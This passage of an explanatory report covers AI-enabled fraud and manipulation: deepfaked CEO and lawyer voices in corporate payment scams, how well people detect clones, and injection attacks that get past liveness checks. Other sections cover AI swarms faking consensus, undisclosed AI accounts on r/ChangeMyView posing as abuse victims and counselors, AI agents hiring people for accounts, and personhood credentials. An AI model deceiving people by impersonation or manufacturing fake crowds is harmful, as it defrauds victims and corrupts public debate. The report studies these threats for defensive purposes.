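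No identity check would have helped the finance director, because the order came from the real chairman. A check could have exposed the fraud only one step earlier, if Molesini had called Messina on a number he already had.

### The charges in New York

US prosecutors allege that one network used almost the same method on thousands of companies. On November 5, 2026, they announced charges against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested them between June and September, and extradition requests were pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). No court has yet tried the allegations. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026).

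The indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026 and puts the losses at more than $129 million (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026). Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. An employee, often in accounting, got an email from the supposed chief executive asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. They told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom they also impersonated. The supposed lawyer told the employee where to send the money, which the network later converted into cryptocurrency.

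Prosecutors say Soall usually played the British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call." The script included language meant to convince employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). A colleague who had not been on the calls would have had no reason to trust either voice and could have asked awkward questions. Real deals often require secrecy too, so the instruction would not have seemed strange. Edelson reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) that in one case the fraudsters told an employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

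Referring employees to a fake lawyer also made the imitation easier. People who have heard their chief executive speak for years may notice if the voice sounds wrong, but most accounting staff have never spoken to a partner at an international law firm, so the impostor only has to sound like a lawyer.

Prosecutors itemized six losses totaling about $31.9 million, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other thefts were of similar size, about 24 companies paid. Even if the network had approached only 2,000 companies, it would have succeeded with a little over 1% of them and taken an average of $64,500 per company approached.

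That average would easily pay for a flight to each company, so if employees had insisted on meeting in person, the fraudsters' main obstacle would have been finding convincing doubles.

### Ferrari's question

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from someone claiming to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender used an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition and told the executive to expect a nondisclosure agreement from a lawyer. Bloomberg reported that a caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said the matter was too confidential for his usual number.

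The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked the caller to name a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

The approach was very similar to the one that later worked at Fideuram, but the Ferrari executive asked for the title of a book mentioned in a private conversation, which the fraudster could not copy from a recording. A voice clone can reproduce how Vigna talks, and a language model can predict what he might say, but neither can supply that title.

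A question like this works only while the answer stays private. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, a fraudster who had broken into either mailbox could have found it. A vague question such as "How was your holiday?" is much weaker because almost anyone can answer it. Real executives also forget things, so a wrong answer is a reason to check further but not proof of fraud.

The executive also asked the question only after becoming suspicious, and might never have asked it if the clone had been better or the phone line worse.

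### Whether people can spot a clone

Experiments suggest that companies cannot count on employees being as suspicious as the Ferrari executive. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. When one was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, listeners thought the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. In a separate test, listeners judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated. They recognized about 60% of the AI voices, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

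To fool a finance officer, a cloned voice has to sound like the chief financial officer, which the first result covers, and sound human, which the second covers. These clones often passed each test.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. On average, people classified 55.5% of items correctly (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which is compatible with guessing.

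| Type of item | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |

People were more accurate with help, such as training with feedback or support from detection software, but they still averaged only about 65%.

People detected fakes better in some experiments. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played English or Mandarin speech to 529 people, who recognized 73% of the fakes. Those fakes came from older software and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew. The experiments differ too much to show a trend, but voice cloning has improved since then, and people's ability to detect it has probably not improved as much.

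Trying harder may not help people detect deepfakes much. Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, found that participants judged about 58% of videos correctly and tended to mistake fakes for real videos. Neither paying them for accuracy nor telling them why detection mattered made them more accurate. Participants also overestimated their ability, which is worrying in anyone who has to decide whether to verify a caller.

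None of these experiments closely resembles a fraud. The participants knew that some items were fake and had nothing else to focus on, which should have made detection easier. But most of them did not know the speakers, whereas a finance officer may know an executive's voice and habits very well. The cases suggest that familiarity can either help or hinder detection, since it seems to have helped the Ferrari executive, but it misled Molesini.

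Fraudsters' use of a second cloned voice suggests that real targets rarely listen for fakes, and that the second voice gains more trust than it loses. If targets had a 60% chance of catching each cloned voice, and the chances were independent, they would miss both only 16% of the time, so adding a second voice would be a serious risk for the fraudster.

### When generated video replaces the camera

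Companies increasingly leave this kind of judgment to software, especially when a customer opens an account from home. The software typically compares a short video of the customer with the photo on an identity document and runs a liveness check on the video.

A fraudster can attack the liveness check in two ways. One is to show the camera a fake, such as a mask or a screen displaying another person's face. This leaves traces that software can look for, including glare, flat surfaces and the pattern of a screen's pixels. The other is an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and so leaves none of those traces.

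If the software prompts the applicant to blink or turn their head, a face generated in real time can do so. The face comparison and the liveness check both assume that the video came from a camera pointed at the applicant, so both can fail together if it did not.

Better image analysis can catch some of these videos, but checking where the video came from is a more direct remedy. This is easiest on equipment the provider controls, such as the supervised kiosks in NIST's guidelines. Fraudsters using their own phones or computers can take as long as they like to hide signs of tampering.

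A certified liveness check can still be easy to fool with an injection attack. The main international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers fake objects presented to a camera. Injection attacks need separate tests, for which the European standards body CEN published a specification in 2024.

Fraudsters can also keep trying. If a check stopped 93% of fakes, about the minimum NIST sets for liveness checks, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of getting through at least once. Providers can reduce this risk by limiting attempts, but a fraudster can then try another provider.

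Hong Kong police described a real example when they announced the Arup case. According to CNN's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call with deepfake 'chief financial officer'* (2024), fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts between July and September 2023. On at least 20 occasions, they had used deepfakes of the people on the cards to trick facial recognition software. The owners had reported all eight cards lost, so checking for lost cards could have stopped applications that passed facial recognition.

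Criminals can also use accounts in other people's names to receive stolen money, so a weak identity check at one bank can make it easier to rob another bank's customers.

### What the loss figures leave out

The New York indictment suggests that the FBI's figure for AI-linked business email compromise in 2025, a little over $30 million, is much too low. If the alleged thefts of $129 million were spread evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million would have been stolen in 2025, more than twice the FBI's total for the whole country.

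Some of the alleged victims were abroad and may never have contacted the FBI. American companies account for about 64% of the six itemized losses. If the same share applied to the whole scheme, American companies lost about $49 million in 2025, still well above the FBI's figure.

The FBI's count depends on victims filing a complaint and mentioning AI. Companies may prefer to keep a fraud quiet, and many don't know how it worked. Phone calls often aren't recorded, so victims may be unable to tell a voice clone from a skilled mimic. That uncertainty can also inflate the count, since victims may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that an ordinary impostor fooled them. Bot Mutiny pointed out that even in the New York case, prosecutors did not name the tools or explain how the imitation worked.

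The size of a loss also depends on when it is counted. Fideuram had lost €95 million on the day of the transfers, but banks returned more than half of it. According to Il Post, one bank in China sent back €40 million immediately. The speed of the alarm therefore probably affected the final loss more than anything that happened on the call.

The most important missing figure for judging defenses is the number of failed attempts. Loss totals don't reflect cases like Ferrari's, where the company lost nothing. Nobody can calculate how often a particular check works without knowing how many companies received such calls and what each of them checked.

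### Recognition or payment procedure

Heaton, who works at a British technology consultancy, argued that the alleged New York fraud succeeded because the process let a convincing voice authorize a payment, not because the fakes were perfect. If that is right, companies that worry about recognizing deepfakes are working on the wrong problem.

An attempt described in the coverage of the indictment supports this. In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment firm received a message from a fake chief executive and instructions to contact a fake lawyer. The employee believed them and authorized a transfer of $2.85 million. Edelson reported that the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment, although the employee had been deceived.

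According to FBI figures, about 99% of losses from business email compromise had no known link to AI, so most of these frauds apparently succeeded without a cloned voice. A rule that prevents payments based on fraudulent emails should usually prevent payments based on cloned voices too.

The Arup fraud is harder to explain this way. The employee distrusted the first message and paid only after the video meeting, which served as a check and would have been a fairly good one a few years earlier. Without the fake faces, the employee's suspicion might well have ended the fraud. Better procedure could still have stopped it, because Arup had the chance to ask headquarters before each of the 15 transfers.

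The Fideuram case shows that adding people to a procedure is not always enough. The chairman and the finance director both took part in the payment, but the director was acting on the chairman's belief. Two approvals are much safer than one only if the second person checks the request independently, which is especially difficult when the first person is their boss.

On balance, Heaton's objection is right about the remedy but understates what deepfakes changed, because they defeated informal checks that staff had good reason to trust. Training people to recognize fakes seems unlikely to restore those checks, given how little it improved accuracy in experiments. A payment rule can work even when everyone on the call is fooled, if it requires a check through a separate channel.

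A visit from the real executive would have exposed the impostor at any of these companies, but a phone call to the executive would have done so with much less effort. The last column of the table gives a check that stopped the fraud or probably would have.

| Case | Check relied on | Result | Check that stopped it or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong loan and account applications, 2023 | Software that compared a face with a stolen identity card | Deepfakes fooled the software at least 20 times | A search of cards reported lost |
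| Arup, 2024 | Familiar faces and voices in a video meeting | HK$200 million lost | Asking headquarters before the first transfer |
| Ferrari, 2024 | The chief executive's voice, then a private question | Nothing lost | The question about the book |
| New York investment firm, 2024 (alleged) | Messages from a false chief executive and a false lawyer | $2.85 million authorized, but the payment stopped | Action by the operations department |
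| Other companies in the New York indictment, 2024–2026 (alleged) | The chief executive's voice or face, then a lawyer's confirmation | More than $129 million lost | A colleague's independent call to the real chief executive |
| Fideuram, 2026 | A message from the group's chief executive, then a known lawyer's voice | €95 million sent, about €36 million still missing | The chairman's own call to the chief executive on a known number |

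## Fake crowds and the limit of one credential per person

A finance officer can expose someone impersonating the chief executive by calling the executive on a known number, but can't use that call to check whether a supplier's two hundred positive reviews came from two hundred customers. Personhood credentials address this problem by limiting how many accounts each person can open. They give less protection the more cheaply someone can rent other people's credentials.

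### How a false majority persuades

A crowd can persuade even if each member adds very little. Suppose 60% of a good supplier's customers are satisfied, compared with 40% of a bad supplier's, and the officer thinks this supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. One warm review from a random customer raises the chance that the supplier is good from 50% to 60%. Ten warm reviews from ten random customers raise it to about 98%. But if one operator wrote all ten, and would have written them for anyone who paid, the chance is still 50%. The officer can weigh each review sensibly and still be badly wrong by assuming the reviewers are independent.

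A single fake vote can influence how real people vote. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave one false upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news site. Those comments ended up with scores 25% higher, on average, than comments left alone. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

Fake accounts used to behave too much alike, which is how platforms caught them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned that AI removes this weakness. They defined a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions and can work across several platforms. They need little human oversight, and one operator could run thousands of them.

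Schroeder and colleagues were most concerned about "synthetic consensus." Agents could like one another's posts and plant the same view in communities that usually disagree, so that the view appears to have support on all sides. They could also target one person, such as a journalist, with abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger.

The paper presents these harms as possibilities and does not test a swarm. Its main historical example is the 2016 Twitter campaign by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran false American accounts. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues pointed out that the campaign depended on human workers, who are slower and more expensive than AI, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. A swarm could plausibly have more effect, but the example doesn't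 show how much more.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known field test of undisclosed AI accounts took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts reply to these posts without telling anyone.

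Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the poster's history. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harm. The account usually replied within about half an hour.

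| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal details made little or no difference. The gap between AI and human users is much larger, but the comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it posted the best of 16 drafts while the human average includes careless replies. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with experienced users who had earned many deltas, and the personalized version did better than 98% of them.

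They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would have been about 7%, assuming the three groups were about the same size. That is still more than twice the human rate. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticized the lack of controls for deleted posts, trolls and bots, since some of the accounts the AI persuaded may have been automated.

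Reddit later let the moderators release the AI's comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and in 65% it appealed to first-hand experience. The archive does not show which version of the system wrote each comment, so outsiders cannot use it to recalculate the success rates.

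The comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, almost exactly one in each, so the experiment tested how well an AI can persuade while posing as one person. It provides no evidence about the effect of many accounts agreeing with one another. The people the AI persuaded had also asked others to challenge their views, which most targets of propaganda have not done.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The users knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the result does not show how persuasive fake human accounts would be. But it suggests that a high success rate among people who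 have come for an argument may not carry over to ordinary use.

### The dispute over consent

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned about the experiment only after it had ended. In an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they objected that their rules ban undisclosed AI and that nobody had agreed to take part. The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators said the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

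The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, although Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study. The university also told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

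No user had ever accused the accounts of being AI, which the researchers took as a warning sign. But before the moderators made their announcement, Reddit's own staff had removed 21 of the 34 accounts in Jaidka and Ahmed's count for violating the site's terms.

### What a limit per person changes

A limit of one account per person would have forced the Zurich team to find 34 people to open its 34 accounts. It would not have limited the number of comments, because the archive averages about 13 a day, which a single account could easily post. But that account's public history would have shown its user claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a hospital patient, and a suspicious reader could have noticed.

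The limit of one credential per person has more effect on fake crowds, because a thousand accounts then require a thousand people. Many websites instead ask new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Workers have solved these for as little as $1 per thousand, so the puzzles add almost nothing to the cost of a fake crowd.

Bans also become more effective, because a banned person can't simply open another account. Suppose an operator wants to keep a thousand accounts running and the platform catches a fifth of them each month. By the twelfth month, the operator will have had to recruit 3,200 people, any of whom could report the scheme.

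People can still rent out their credentials. Porcelli pointed out that under a strict limit of one, a person who does this gives up their own place on the site, so the credential's owner and the person renting it cannot both appear there. Renting therefore transfers places from some people to others without adding any. But losing a place matters little to people who never planned to use the site, and the operator of a fake crowd can look for such people anywhere in the world.

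### Idena's puppeteers

Idena, the network whose members prove they are human by taking tests at the same time, has already faced such a market. It launched in August 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces what happened over the next three years.

Every one to three weeks, Idena members had two minutes to solve six puzzles that involved putting pictures into a meaningful order. Bots failed these tests during the period studied, and even an unusually quick person could manage only two or three accounts. Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A seller could take a buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked earnings, leaving the buyer with a closed account,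 so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators got around this by paying participants to take each test while keeping the keys for themselves. Some modified the software to hide the keys from participants. One Russian operator admitted to having more than 500 participants, and an Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part.

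By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and almost half of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator there could pay the local wage and keep most of the reward.

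The regular tests that made it hard to hold several accounts also let operators repeatedly hire people to take them. Personhood credentials have the same problem if they expire or require renewal, as Adler and colleagues wanted. Renewal prevents a buyer from keeping a credential forever, unless the buyer pays its owner to come back and renew it.

Idena had more success when it changed how it counted votes. From March 2021, members could openly assign their accounts to a pool, which got only one vote however many accounts it held. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. A review site could count a group of coordinated accounts as one, but it would have to find them first. Pool operators on Idena revealed their pools because pooling saved them money, and someone running a fake crowd has no such incentive.

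The 40% figure rests partly on inference. Ohlhaver and colleagues could see that operators controlled the keys, but not what each participant had understood or agreed to. Nikulin is also a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens. The study shows that thousands of people will hand over a proof of personhood for very little money, but it does not show the operators, who were after rewards, using the accounts to persuade anyone.

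### The price of a thousand accounts

An AI system can now recruit people itself through RentAHuman.ai, which launched in February 2026 and lets software post tasks and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks listed on the site two weeks after its launch. About a third came through channels built for software, although people could have posted some of these. Nearly all the posters, including every one that used those channels, appeared on the site as "human," so workers could not tell whether a person or software was hiring them.

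The median task paid $25 per worker. Accounts were cheaper. One poster offered $12 to $15 for a new Gmail account registered with Google's phone service, and one of the listings for these accounts had up to 100 places and drew 87 applications. Another task offered 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account.

None of these is a credential limited to one per person. The closest comparisons are a verified account on an American financial platform, for which one poster offered $150, and a World ID, which people get by having their irises scanned. Ohlhaver and colleagues cited a 2023 allegation that a World ID had sold for $30.

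| What the buyer gets | Price each | Price of a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| A solved CAPTCHA | $0.001 | $1 |
| A follow from a real person | $1 | $1,000 |
| A Gmail account registered with Google's phone service | $12 to $15 | $12,000 to $15,000 |
| A World ID (alleged) | $30 | $30,000 |
| A verified account on a financial platform | $150 | $150,000 |

The figures from RentAHuman.ai are offers, and posters had filled fewer than 3% of the places. A real credential would probably cost more than a Gmail account because its owner can't simply make another. A buyer who needed a thousand at once might also have to offer more for each.

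A well-funded campaign could still afford a thousand credentials. In a 2018 indictment, US prosecutors put the monthly budget of the project that included the Internet Research Agency's American campaign at more than $1.25 million. A thousand credentials would have cost about 2.4% of one month's budget at $30 each, and 12% at $150 each.

The limit is a bigger obstacle to small-time cheats than to people attempting large frauds. Two hundred false reviews from verified people would cost $6,000 at $30 each, compared with 20 cents for two hundred solved CAPTCHAs. A restaurant owner might decide that $6,000 is too much. A fraudster seeking $400,000 from the finance officer's company would, on average, recover the $6,000 if the reviews raised the chance of payment by 1.5 percentage points. The officer can put more trust in verified reviews when little money is at stake, but should not treat them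 as a reason to approve a large payment.

### Real names and check marks

Governments and platforms can go further and require people to prove their names. This makes it easier to trace someone who rents out an account, but it also exposes everyone else's identity.

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, though users could still appear under a nickname. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012 as a violation of free speech. It found that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign websites.

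Readers may also mistake proof of a speaker's identity for a reason to believe the speaker. Vaidya and colleagues tested this in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019), which reports two online studies with 748 and 2,041 participants. Participants saw tweets from unfamiliar accounts, some with Twitter's "verified" badge. The badge had no significant effect on whether they would share a tweet or act on it. This offers some reassurance that identity checks don't make people easier to persuade, but the studies did not test badges on familiar names or many verified accounts together.

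A badge can do more harm when it supports an impersonation. Until November 2022, a check mark on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed who owned the account. Twitter then began selling the mark for $8 a month without verifying buyers' identities. Someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly had to apologize for the confusion, and Twitter suspended sales within days. Readers had learned to rely on the mark when Twitter verified identities, and it looked the same after Twitter stopped.

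### The cost to anonymous speech

Schroeder and colleagues wrote that "proof-of-human" was "no panacea." Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules may deter bots, but they also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder's team still considered stronger proof of where messages come from one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, and suggested letting verified people post anonymously.

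In the Reddit experiment, an AI posed as a survivor of sexual abuse. A rule requiring real names could silence such an AI, but it could also silence real survivors, some of whom may be willing to describe their abuse only under a false name. A personhood credential would let them keep posting anonymously. It would not prove that a story was true, and the unlinkability that protects survivors would also protect someone who had rented out a credential.

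The finance officer can judge the size of a crowd without knowing anyone's name, so a site could let anyone post but count only credential holders in its ratings and votes. Fewer readers might then see posts from people without a credential. Schroeder and colleagues worried about a similar effect, in which readers and ranking systems overwhelmed by AI posts turn to verified and famous accounts, and ordinary people lose their audience.

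## Real people who speak a machine's words

Limiting each person to one account on a review site doesn't show who wrote that person's reviews. Identity checks have the same limitation when people meet. Suppose the supplier's sales manager visits the finance officer to ask for the $400,000, wearing a hidden earpiece and repeating word for word what an AI generates. The officer inspects the manager's passport, calls the supplier on a known number to confirm the visit, and asks for a personhood credential. The manager passes all three checks because the manager's identity is genuine.

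The argument for this defense holds only if physical presence or verified identity is evidence of where the words came from, and not just of a real person in the room or behind the account. In this meeting, the officer has excellent evidence that a person is present but no evidence about the source of that person's words.

### Cyranoids and echoborgs

In the late 1970s, the social psychologist Stanley Milgram, best known for his experiments on obedience, set up meetings in which one person listened through a hidden earpiece to someone in another room and immediately repeated the words aloud, a technique called speech shadowing. Milgram called the pair a "cyranoid," after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet tells a handsome but inarticulate man what to say to a woman. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) reports that a practiced shadower's delay is about a quarter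 of a second, roughly the length of a syllable.

In one pilot study, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who spoke words supplied by Milgram, and none of the teachers noticed. Milgram died before publishing a journal article on the method, and Gillespie and Corti later tested it more systematically. In their first experiment, 40 people each talked for ten minutes with an adult who either spoke freely or repeated another adult's words. In the second, 72 people in small groups interviewed a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor, each of whom spoke either their own words or the other's. Participants in both experiments assumed that the person in front of them was the author of the words.

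The same two psychologists then replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg." *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reported three experiments comparing reading a chatbot's replies on a screen with hearing a person speak them.

| What participants believed or knew | Response | Text on a screen | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of their two partners was a chatbot | Mistook the chatbot for the human | 0 of 21 | 2 of 20 |
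| Their partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or only imitating a chatbot | Thought the partner was imitating one | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Their partner was another participant | Felt they had talked to a computer | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The last experiment most resembles the officer's meeting because nobody had mentioned chatbots beforehand. A researcher in the next room typed what the participant said into the chatbot and read its reply into the shadower's earpiece.

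Fifteen of the 20 face-to-face participants suspected that their partner was acting or giving scripted answers, and the group felt less comfortable on average than those who read the replies on a screen. Some guessed that the study was about talking to shy people or people with a disability. Seeing a human body led them to explain the odd replies as a quirk of the person. A finance officer might similarly decide that a visitor was nervous or had over-rehearsed a sales pitch.

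The chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, were very weak by today's standards. They often lost track of the conversation, and their replies took four to six seconds on average to reach the participant. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a newer test of whether judges can tell AI from humans, in which AI systems playing a human character fooled the judges more than half the time. A stand-in relaying one of these systems' replies would probably arouse much less suspicion than Corti and Gillespie's shadowers did.

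The experiments were small, however, and the participants were meeting the shadower for the first time. Gillespie and Corti asked how long people would take to notice that their romantic partner was repeating someone else's words, but did not test this. After six years of weekly conversations, the finance officer might well notice if the chief financial officer began to talk like someone else.

Words can also be more effective when people believe a human chose them. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study suggesting that AI can create more emotional closeness than humans do in deep conversations, provided people think the AI is a person. Seeing the stand-in's face would give listeners a very good reason to believe that the words are a person's own.

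Speaking through a human slows an AI down, which may make it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that an AI limited to human speed and message length only tied with coached elite debaters. But that AI sent about 51 words every 90 seconds, to match people who were typing. A stand-in speaking at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute could say more than four times as much in the same time.

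### Messages from their real senders

Most people who pass on a machine's words don't need an earpiece. An executive can ask a chatbot to draft an email, glance at it and send it from a verified account. The recipient can be sure whose account the email came from, but not whether the executive thought about its contents.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested how people judge the senders of such messages. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but they told participants different things about them. Participants who believed AI had written the email rated Alex about 1.7 standard deviations lower on qualities such as sincerity and diligence than those who believed Alex had written it. Those who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who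 believed Alex was the author.

A fourth group heard that the email could have come from either Alex or a chatbot. They rated it as if there were only a 19% chance that AI had written it. Yet 46% of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The scenarios were imaginary, so people might be more careful with their own money at stake. In an article for the University of Michigan, Molnar described two experiments with more than 1,300 people in which most participants likewise did not consider that a personal message could be AI-generated.

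Senders have a reason not to mention that they used AI. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals, which found that managers who rely heavily on AI for routine emails risk losing their employees' trust, even though the emails look more professional.

Recipients can't count on recognizing AI writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by people or AI. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much. They tended to treat features such as mentions of family as evidence of a human writer, though these were just as common in AI-written profiles. When the researchers selected AI profiles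 with these features, readers judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

That study used older models, but newer results suggest that practice matters more than the model. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing on the first 60. Five people who often used it judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong only once. But one of the five missed 25 of the 30 articles by a more advanced model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and all 30 that it wrote when prompted to sound more human. A company could train or hire people who are good at spotting AI writing, but it would need several of them to read each important message.

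These tests also had a clear right answer, but there is none when a person and an AI write a message together. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) gave 21 writers the same chatbot and warned half of them that software would scan their work for AI. The 251 judges, who did not know that every writer had access to AI, were asked which of two texts a human had written, and they chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Even with a perfect detector, the finance officer could learn only that an executive had used AI, not whether the executive had checked the account number.

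Readers can also suspect that a person's own words came from a machine. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which only 64% of people who chatted with a human adviser believed the adviser was human. A personhood credential could have reassured the other 36%, but it would have done so equally well if the adviser had been pasting in an AI's replies.

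### Coached staff and sincere believers

Companies already give their staff live prompts during conversations. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026) describes a system that listens to sales calls and looks up details, such as insurance deductibles, that a salesperson may not remember. Similar tools could work in person. The assistant in *LLAMAPIE* (2025) whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear when the wearer seems to need help. *ChatAR* (2025) describes a headset that displays information during a conversation and places the text so that the other person is less likely to notice the wearer reading.

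Politicians already deliver speeches by speechwriters, and call center staff already read from scripts, but Gillespie and Corti pointed out that a prepared speech can't adapt to a two-way conversation. If the finance officer raises an objection that the script's author never considered, a salesperson with a live AI assistant can have an answer in seconds, without having to improvise or ask a manager.

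There is still little evidence that AI coaching makes people more persuasive. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a survey in which 77% of Alibaba's customer service staff agreed that AI suggestions made them faster, but this doesn't show that they became more persuasive. In a negotiation experiment described in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people with an AI adviser or coach did not do detectably better than people without one. People who let an AI negotiate for them seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

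Preparation with AI has also shown little effect on persuasiveness. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their earlier conversations. Afterward they made more factual claims but were not clearly more persuasive. Political campaigns also use AI for practice. Volunteers at an event run by Campaign Lab built a bot to help first-time canvassers prepare for doorstep conversations. A canvasser who has practiced this way still has to choose the words at the door, unlike someone who repeats an AI's every sentence.

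Some people repeat what a chatbot told them because they believe it. A chief financial officer who requests a payment because a chatbot persuaded them it was needed isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag the request. The officer may also have forgotten which facts came from the chatbot and which from the company's records. In the similar Fideuram fraud, the bank's finance director took a genuine order from a chairman who had believed a fraudster.

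### Lending a credential to a program

People can also let an AI agent use their credentials, and some designers allow this on purpose. Porcelli's design for proving personhood to websites has a property called "delegation tolerance." In Porcelli's example, a reader named Alice may have a program fetch pages using her allowance of tokens. The sites admit the program because she vouches for it and turn away programs that nobody vouches for.

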